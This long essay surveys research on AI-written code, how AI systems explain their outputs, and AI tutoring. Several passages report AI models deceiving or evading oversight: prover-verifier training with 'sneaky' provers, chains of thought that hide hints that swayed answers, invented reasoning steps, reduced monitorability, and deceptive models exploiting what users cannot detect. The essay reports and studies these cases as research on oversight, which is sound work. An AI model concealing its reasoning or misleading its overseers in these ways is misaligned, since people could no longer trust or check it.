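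*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to extend. The trial followed a plan registered in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), with new developers randomly assigned to extend existing solutions without AI. It found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code took more or less effort to extend. The trial involved early assistants, and today's agents write much larger changes. But if the finding holds, AI-assisted code may be no harder for a stranger to read, though the team would no longer have an author who knows it much better than a stranger does.

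### A debt in understanding

Technical debt, the term that Cohn borrowed for proofs, comes from a comparison that the programmer Ward Cunningham made in 1992. Developers now use "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt" for working code that they do not understand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources written by practitioners, who describe software that is harder to maintain, developers who lose expertise and teams that no longer share an understanding of their own system. These reports come from people who have noticed a problem, so they do not show how common it is.

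Oertel and colleagues define the debt as a person understanding a system too little to do a particular task. By this definition, a developer who can safely call a function may have no debt until a customer wants the function changed. Some debts never cause a problem, because teams delete a lot of code before anyone has to revise it.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accept code before they can explain it. When a fault appears, some of them ask the AI to diagnose and repair it, then rerun their old tests to check whether anything else broke. This can work well if the AI is available and can find the fault. It offers little protection if the tests themselves rest on a misunderstanding, because nobody on the team knows the code well enough to notice.

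The experiments described here lasted a few hours at most, so they cannot show whether the debt grows over months. Developers in Oertel and colleagues' study gained the understanding they lacked in half a minute. Their situation differs from that of a team whose agents produce code faster than anyone can review it, and the comparison with financial debt gives no way to estimate how fast that team's gap in understanding would grow.

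### Before accepting an AI-written change

A developer who is responsible for a change can check their understanding of it in five steps. No experiment described above assigned people to follow any of these steps, so the evidence for them is indirect at best.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Predict what the change will do, then run it | None for the habit itself. Balepur and colleagues used predictions only as test questions. |
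| Ask the AI for its reasons and for alternatives | Mixed. People who sought explanations did well in Shen and Tamkin's study and poorly in Balepur and colleagues'. |
| Trace one input through the code by hand | Indirect. Students who understood more went back to the code more often in the 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues. |
| Alter a requirement and change the code to match | Indirect. Students who understood more were better at extending their programs in Balepur and colleagues' study. |
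| Explain the change to a colleague | Useful as a test, since it exposed the developer who had passed 112 tests. Qiao and colleagues say its value in everyday review is untested. |

The conflict over explanations depends on results from very few people. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any group, although they had started out knowing slightly more about web programming than most. Students whose requests referred to specific code averaged 74%. Developers have to look at the code before they can ask a specific question, whereas a general request such as "explain the whole project" may produce a long answer that they can read passively. This difference would explain why the two studies disagree, but neither was designed to test it.

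How closely people inspected the agent's edits also mattered. The seven students who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, and the six who sometimes accepted changes by just sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The first group had started with more knowledge, which probably explains part of the gap.

An invented example shows how the steps work. An office wants to know whether a meeting room is free, and an AI agent supplies this function:

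```
def is_free(start, end, bookings):
    for b_start, b_end in bookings:
        if b_start <= start < b_end or b_start < end <= b_end:
            return False
    return True
```

The agent adds a summary: "Returns True if the room is free. Rejects any request that starts or ends during an existing booking, and allows back-to-back bookings."

The second sentence of the summary is accurate, and the function passes tests based on it. If the room has a booking from 10 to 11, the function refuses requests for 9:30 to 10:30, 10:30 to 11:30 and 10 to 11. It allows 9 to 10 and 11 to 12. A developer who bases their predictions on the summary will probably be satisfied and stop testing.

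A reader can find the fault by asking what happens when a request starts before an existing booking and ends after it. If the room is booked from 10 to 11 and the request is for 9 to 12, the first comparison checks whether 9 falls within the booking, and the second checks whether 12 does. Neither does, so the function returns True and the room is double-booked from 10 to 11.

Asking for an alternative can lead to the same discovery. Two bookings clash exactly when each starts before the other ends, which in code is

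start < b_end and b_start < end

A developer who asks when this shorter condition and the original give different answers will find the long request. Changing a requirement also helps. If the office wants 15 minutes between meetings, the developer can add that to both end times in the shorter condition, but has to reconsider four comparisons in the original. Anyone who explains the original to a colleague has to justify its false assumption that a clashing request must start or end during a booking.

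Asking the AI "Is this correct?" is less useful than asking about a particular request, because the developer can only believe or doubt the reply. They can check an answer about a particular request by running the function. A current model would probably get a function this short right, or find the fault when asked. In a large change, though, the missing case may depend on a rule that is in another file or was never written down, and a developer who doesn't know what the program is for is unlikely to think of it.

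## Getting an AI to explain what an AI produced

A developer who asks an AI agent to explain its code usually takes whatever explanation the agent gives. Some researchers try to design the explainer instead. They have to decide which model should explain a result, whether it should write a fixed text or hold a conversation, and whether to reward it for explanations readers like or for what readers can do afterwards.

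*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes the challenge for scientific results as expressing a machine's discoveries in terms that scientists can "recognize, understand, and value".

### Letting the same model solve and explain

The model that produced a result is the obvious candidate to explain it, since it has the intermediate steps and using it avoids the risk that a second system will misread them. But a model can have the steps without being able to explain why they worked. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) compares models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of their grammar.

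Training can also make a model's own explanations harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less intensive training.

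To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between two models. A "prover" writes solutions, and a "verifier", whose initial training took about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, estimates whether they are correct. Each round begins by training the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know. The prover then trains in a "helpful" role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which rewards incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers add the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

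The reward that worked best was

reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem. The value of c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. An incorrect solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore earns 0.8 in the sneaky role and loses 0.8 in the helpful role. A correct solution that scores below average loses 1, so the prover gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow.

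The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is correct, but the first step uses the wrong number from the problem.

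In the main human test, 75 paid judges had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than its earlier ones. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. The trained prover also solved considerably more problems than the starting model.

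The gain in readability came with a smaller gain in accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without it.

The results also depended on the verifier's strength. When the verifier was ten times weaker, training became unstable and the prover padded its solutions with empty phrases. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. These limits are uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the training separately for each size. If the limits hold, the method may work poorly for results far beyond human ability, because people would then resemble the verifier that was too weak.

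The human test also measured whether judges could catch errors, which is narrower than understanding. A judge who notices that 5 × 9 is not 36 may still be unable to solve the next problem. A solution that is easy to check also does not have to describe how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

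### Giving the explanation to a second model

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the loss in accuracy came from using the same text both to find the answer and to explain it. One model could instead reason in whatever way gives the best answers, and a second model could turn that reasoning into a readable solution. They also wanted to leave the first model's reasoning alone because pressure to make it look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

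Kim and Lee built such a system from small open models. They trained a "solver" for correctness, then froze it. A "translator" learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a weaker verifier could check it, while a sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model they trained with a version of the older game reached 22.3%. They acknowledge that this model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the difference.

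The paper calls a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's work, and 99.8% of the translations did. That is a weak requirement, because the translator could reach the same answer by an unrelated argument, much as OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes departed from the manuscript. It also meant that on the 43% of problems the solver got wrong, the translator had to make the best case it could for the wrong answer and leave the verifier to reject it.

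The reader in this experiment was another language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but did not test them on people.

A separate explainer has advantages that this experiment does not measure. It can explain the output of a system that cannot write, such as a chess program, and developers can replace it without retraining the solver. They can also train it on records that the solver never had. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues imagine a model trained on a project's whole history, including its code changes, failed experiments and the developers' discussions. Such a model could point a newcomer to an attempt that failed two years earlier. But a separate explainer can also add errors of its own, so somebody has to compare its explanation with the original output.

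### Rewarding approval or performance

The easiest way for developers to reward an explainer is to ask readers which explanations they prefer. Collecting these ratings costs little and doesn't require known answers. Readers' approval has some value because they can tell when an explanation is confusing or too long, and one that nobody finishes won't teach anyone.

The explainer may learn to convince readers without helping them. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. In each round the prover eventually found ways to win with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped when fewer than a fifth of its solutions were right. Verifiers trained on these failures generally became harder to fool, but human judges were not significantly more accurate on solutions from later rounds. The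 human result comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have distorted it.

The alternative is to reward an explanation for what the reader can do with it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, developed such a measure, called "transfer utility". They collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the working notes a model writes before it answers) from 12 open models working on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. They cut each trace at many points, gave the part before the cut to a weaker language model, again in place of a human reader, and recorded whether the weaker model could then reach the right answer.

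Transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all the cuts. If one set of traces lets a reader solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the problems after each successive quarter, its average is 50%. Another set that gives the answer away only in the last quarter might score 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, for an average of 40%. The measure therefore favours traces that help the reader along the way, but traces that give the answer away early would also score well. To rule out this effect, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the parts before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

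Across the 12 models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how useful a model's notes were to weaker readers. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first. These results weaken the case for letting a model explain itself simply by showing its work, at least if people read the way small models do.

Length probably affects people and small models differently. Traces from OpenReasoning-32B, which came second for usefulness, averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words), while those from Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, averaged 686. A small model can process the longer traces in full, but a person may give up or lose track among the repeated and abandoned attempts. An explainer trained only on a model's performance might therefore learn to write more than most people would tolerate.

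Rewarding the explainer for how well people perform would avoid this mismatch, but each reward would require a person to study an explanation and then take a test. Human performance is therefore easier to use for evaluating a finished explainer than for training one.

### A fixed text or a conversation

A fixed text is the same for everyone, so experts can check it once, criticise it and cite it, and a reader who finds an error can report it for everyone's benefit. A conversation that disappears when the window closes doesn't allow this. King wants AI scientists to produce two linked records of each discovery: a conventional paper for people and a structured file of claims, data and protocols that other machines can check.

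The writer of a fixed text has to guess what the reader already knows. Kim and colleagues argue that, on a complex subject, the writer must therefore rely on luck or write at length. They propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model takes the initiative in a long conversation, tracks what the user knows, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. This tracking can be as simple as remembering that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or as elaborate as keeping an explicit map of what the user knows and what they confuse.

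Their main example extends the AlphaZero study. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model might learn from conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, answer questions about them and teach the new idea in stages. The grandmasters in the actual study had only the puzzles and AlphaZero's lines to learn from.

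Kim and colleagues respond to the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine. They say the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and improve it with the user's help. This would preserve the conclusions, but a reader with different gaps in their knowledge would need a different conversation.

The paper argues its position with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. Its proposal is hard to test because each person gets a different explanation, shaped by their replies. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development and eventually testing with real people. A stand-in may be able to answer questions about the material before it gets the explanation, which would make a poor explainer look good. In its small trial, the coding assistant TARS adapted explanations to human users, but they were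 developers reading programs, not people learning an idea that nobody had known before.

Kim and colleagues value people's understanding of AI for its own sake, as well as for fixing models. They want people to keep learning from AI systems so that they do not fall further behind them. They believe this would also counter a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems they cannot understand. But ignorance is only one reason people might lose influence. A company may know exactly what control it is giving up and still let an AI system decide because its competitors do. Explanations would help more in that case if they made it cheaper to keep a person involved.

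The proposal also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its user. For high-stakes uses they recommend "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals rather than relying on what the model says. The model's picture of the user adds another risk, because a deceptive model could use the gaps in her understanding to work out which falsehoods she could not detect.

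In a proposed method called "open-model surgery", researchers would question a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, and ask it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could observe. This might expose some lies, but a consistent story would not prove that the model was honest.

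### Judging AI scientists by what people learn

In August 2026 King argued that an explanation from an AI scientist should improve the work of human scientists, "not merely sound fluent". He proposed giving scientists the discovery and testing whether they could then predict results correctly, plan new experiments or solve problems they couldn't solve before. This applies Michie's ultra-strong criterion to systems that do research on their own.

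King makes explanation one of nine criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Evidence for most of the other criteria, such as correctness and novelty, can come from experiments, formal proofs or records of what the system did. For explanation, he asks for a controlled study of human performance. He also distinguishes between mechanistic explanations, mathematical derivations, visualisations and simplifications for teaching. A derivation that helps a number theorist may not help a student, and King wants developers to test each type of explanation with suitable users.

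One objection is that bad teaching doesn't make a discovery less true or useful, and many human scientists would fail such a test. King's scheme partly answers this by reporting each criterion separately, so a system could do very well on correctness and poorly on explanation. Having to publish both results would give a developer a reason to improve the system's explanations, which a single score for discovery would not.

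### An explanation that changes course

Suppose an AI agent has written a program that finds customers in an alphabetical list. For a list of n records, a search takes this many microseconds:

time = 2 + 3 log₂ n

The company has 1,024 customers and is about to merge with another company of the same size. A manager asks an AI explainer whether the program will still be fast enough.

The explainer starts with the formula, telling her that search time grows with the logarithm of the number of records, and that log₂ 1,024 is 10, so a search now takes 32 microseconds. She says this is clear. The explainer then asks her to predict the time for 2,048 records. A fixed text would have continued to the next topic, and an explainer that had learned to seek approval would have had no reason to doubt her.

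She answers 62. She has kept the fixed 2 and doubled the 30, rather than doubling the total to get 64, so she can read the formula but thinks a logarithm doubles when the list does. To check, the explainer asks her what the 10 counts, and she doesn't know.

The explainer stops talking about logarithms. It checks the program's code to see what happens at each step, then asks her to imagine a list of eight names. The program looks in the middle, works out which half must contain the customer and discards the other half. Eight names become four, then two, then one, so the search takes three steps of 3 microseconds each, plus the fixed 2. When the explainer asks about 16 names, she says four steps, because the first step leaves eight. She then returns to her own list and works out that 1,024 names take ten steps and 2,048 take eleven, so searching 2,048 names takes 35 microseconds.

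She might have reached 35 just by noticing that each doubling adds 3. So the explainer asks what would happen if someone pasted the new company's customers at the end of the old list. She replies that the names would no longer be in alphabetical order, so the program might throw away the half with the right customer in it. The explainer had not mentioned this problem. She asks the agent to sort the merged list before anyone uses it.

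## Checking that an explanation matches the thing explained

The manager with the alphabetical list learned something true because the explainer's description of the search program was correct, but she had no way to check it. If the program had read the list from top to bottom, an equally clear lesson about halving would have misled her.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning from its plausibility to people, and to state which of the two they are measuring. Its example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied mainly on the defendant's postcode, the judge may base a decision on a reason that had little to do with the prediction,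 whereas a nonsensical explanation would have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

Training an explainer on human approval favours plausible explanations, because raters cannot see how the model reached its answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need it explained. Suppose a model finds an answer by an odd but reliable shortcut and drafts two explanations, one describing the shortcut and one giving the textbook method. Raters recognise the textbook method and prefer it, so training unintentionally makes such false explanations more common. Ratings do less damage when raters can check the claims themselves, such as a claim about what a program returns. A follow-up paper, *Aligning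 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

### Changing an input

Many explanations name the facts that decided an outcome, and a tester can check them by changing those facts. If a model refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the tester can double the income, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the model still refuses, income may not have been the reason, although a second fault in the application may have been enough to cause the refusal by itself. The tester therefore restores the income and changes details that the explanation did not mention. If a new postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the explanation left out the fact that decided the case.

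Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on 18 language models. The models judged short descriptions, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained their answers. For each description, the researchers found a similar one in the same data that differed in at most two details. Five language models then predicted how the first model would judge the new case. They made one prediction knowing only its earlier answer and another after also reading its explanation. The researchers measured how much the explanation helped:

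gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a fraction of 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, this fraction ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

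However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

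Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations did not look like signs of a hidden bias. In predictions of people's income, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

### Planting a hint

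A tester can also add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. She asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, she checks whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions with a hint added to each, and the hint changes 200 of the answers. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. In the other 140 cases, someone reading the reasoning would not learn that the hint influenced the answer.

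The result covers one kind of influence and excludes the 800 answers that stayed the same, so it does not mean that 70% of the model's explanations are false. Omitting the hint also doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive. The 60 disclosures may still be unfaithful, since a model can mention a hint and then misstate how much it mattered. The figure of 200 is uncertain too, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again. If 40 of the answers would have switched anyway, and none of those 40 mentioned the hint, the hint changed 160 answers and the disclosure rate is 37.5%.

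*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the test developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account was not necessarily complete. In one experiment, models that had learned through further training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

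Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. He measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to a professor, as disclosure and passed the rest to three other AI judges.

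| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
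| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows how much the definition of disclosure matters. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half of it as relying on his opinion. The rest may have named him but argued as if the answer followed from the facts of the question. Sonnet put DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate at 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. A single disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

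Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about how the model reached it. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This matters for teaching because learners normally read the final answer and not the chain of thought.

An AI explainer that looks things up can also be influenced by the documents it reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt included information about the user's preferences, for example their political views, either in the user's own message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. The researchers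 looked for statements in the reasoning that the model was tailoring its answer, a stricter requirement than a mention of the preference.

All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the text was identical. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary spelled it out. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had not taken a side without the cue. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference.

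Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become less informative as models improve, because testers have nothing to look for when a model ignores the hints. In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers on average. Developers' own assessments of the newest models are mixed. Anthropic says the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model then does. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that others are less able to detect what it is doing from its reasoning.

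### Damaging the model

An explanation of how a model works should change when somebody breaks the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this on methods that explain an image classifier by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly affected its output. When they replaced the classifier's learned numbers with random ones, some of the methods still produced almost the same highlights. These highlights looked convincing because they mostly followed the outlines of objects in the picture, but they contained little information about the classifier.

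The same test works on an AI system that explains programs. In the calendar function from earlier, a tester could change the table's entry for March from 2 to 3 and ask for a new explanation. If the explainer still says that each entry follows from the lengths of the months, it probably recognised a famous algorithm and described that without reading the code. An explainer that points out the faulty entry has passed a useful test, although it might have checked only the table. A changed explanation is not enough, because it could be wrong in a different way.

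### Comparing the explanation with the computation

Tests that compare only a system's answers cannot distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from addition. When researchers asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, it described the method taught in school, which adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. But inside the network they found two computations running in parallel, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

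Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, the model could have given a false report without intending to mislead. It had learned a plausible explanation from human text, and nothing had ensured that this explanation matched its computation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the network using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They then identified which features contributed to a given answer. Because the replacement model is an imperfect copy, the result was only a hypothesis, which they tested by changing activity inside the original model.

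For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". The trace suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had not been using the state to find the capital, this change would probably not have produced California's capital.

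The same method can support a stated calculation or cast doubt on it. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it had features for the square root of 64, which matched the steps it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than the Dallas experiment, because the method captures only part of the network's activity. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort to analyze.

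A model's chain of thought may leave out some of its work, even if every sentence in it is true. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many models solve more problems when the prompt is padded with filler text. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, though the way the researchers had to test this model may have affected the result. The filler presumably gave the model room for extra computation that it did not write down.

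Anthropic has since developed a faster method, the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines this method, in which one network turns a model's internal activity into a short English description and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

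Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify something without explaining it. A librarian asked for "the red book by the window" may fetch the right book without learning what it is about. In one experiment, descriptions of a model's activity indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and altered the activity to match, the line ended in "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activity affects the choice of word. Other descriptions suggested that a model believed somebody was testing it, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the supporting experiments can't distinguish such a belief from a reaction to artificial-looking prompts.

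### Errors about the process and errors about the result

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a correct method, but not the one it had used. A model can also describe its process accurately but misdescribe the result. For example, it might correctly report that it found a proof by trying small cases first, and then wrongly claim that the proof works for all numbers when it covers only even ones.

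People can check a description of a proof or program directly, because they can inspect its steps. Someone who doubts that the search program halves the list can add a counter and run it on 1,024 names. If it takes ten steps, the claim holds for that run, and she can read the code to see why. She does not need to know how the AI system came up with the program. Likewise, a mathematician can check a claim that a proof never uses a certain assumption by removing the assumption and seeing whether each step still follows.

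This can still take a lot of work, as the mismatch between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean code showed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, automated part of it with a system that looks for the first error in a proof written in ordinary language. The system splits the proof into small steps, because a computer that proves c directly from a has not confirmed a written argument that goes from a to b and then to c. It translates doubtful steps into Lean and scores how well each translation preserves the meaning:

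score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a translation keeps the conclusion intact (1) but only a quarter of the premises (0.25), and its overall match is 0.8. Its score is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The system uses Lean's verdict as evidence only if the translation is close enough to the original.

On 350 olympiad problems, the system identified the first error, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same language model, GPT-5.4, only read the proofs. On 200 university-level problems, the system scored 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 75%. The system reduces the need for human checking but doesn't remove it, because it still misjudged nearly a fifth of the olympiad proofs and relies on a language model to score the translations.

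A prediction or decision usually has no steps to inspect. Suppose a weather model forecasts rain and an explainer attributes the forecast to an approaching area of low pressure. A meteorologist can confirm that the low pressure exists and often brings rain, and the rain may arrive on time, but none of this shows that the model used the low pressure. To find out, she would have to remove it from the input data and run the model again, or trace the model's computation. An explanation of why a model gave such a result is a claim about the model's process, so checking it requires the slower and less certain tests described above.

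### When the original process does not matter

An explanation can help people learn a result even if it does not describe how the system reached it, but it has to be accurate about the result itself. Mathematicians rarely publish how they found a proof, false starts included, and readers still learn from the tidied version. Claude's description of carrying the 1 would be a good lesson for a child learning to add.

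The process matters more to someone who wants to know when the system will fail. A person using the school method might forget to carry the 1 and get 85. Claude might get 85 because its estimate was too low, and it could make that kind of mistake even in sums with nothing to carry. A tester who believed Claude's explanation would look for errors in sums that need carrying and could miss the others.

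Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are useful without being faithful. It supposedly highlights the words that led to each answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what the system relied on. They would be right to consult the highlights, but would have no warning if an update to the system broke the pattern.

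Researchers can use even an unproven explanation to decide where to look. According to Šekrst and Geld, natural language autoencoders suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. They could confirm the problem in the data without relying on the explanation.

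Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A method might be reliable enough for explaining judgements of film reviews but not answers to factual questions, and people could then use it only for the reviews.

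## Designing an AI tutor that leaves the learner the work

Even an accurate explanation teaches little if the learner only reads it. Cohn made this point about proofs, and research on teaching supports it. People learn more from working on a problem just beyond their present ability, which educators call productive struggle, than from receiving the answer. An AI tutor can end this struggle too early, because it can usually solve the exercise immediately and students often ask it to. Its designers therefore have to decide how much help the tutor should withhold, and what it should do when withholding help no longer benefits the student.

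### Why effort helps

Recalling something strengthens the memory of it more than rereading it does. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students either read a short passage twice or read it once and then wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, those who had read it twice recalled more, 81% compared with 75%. A week later they recalled less, 42% compared with 56%. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions like this "desirable difficulties" because they make practice harder but its results more lasting. The reversal shows why designers can't judge a tutor by how well students do while using it.

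Trying to produce an answer before seeing it also helps because a failed attempt shows learners what they are missing, so the explanation that follows answers a question they already have. Manu Kapur calls teaching this way "productive failure". *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore learning the standard deviation. Some classes first spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over 20 years. The groups made six attempts each on average, and none found the standard formula, which the teacher then taught them. The other classes learned the formula first and solved the football problem afterwards.

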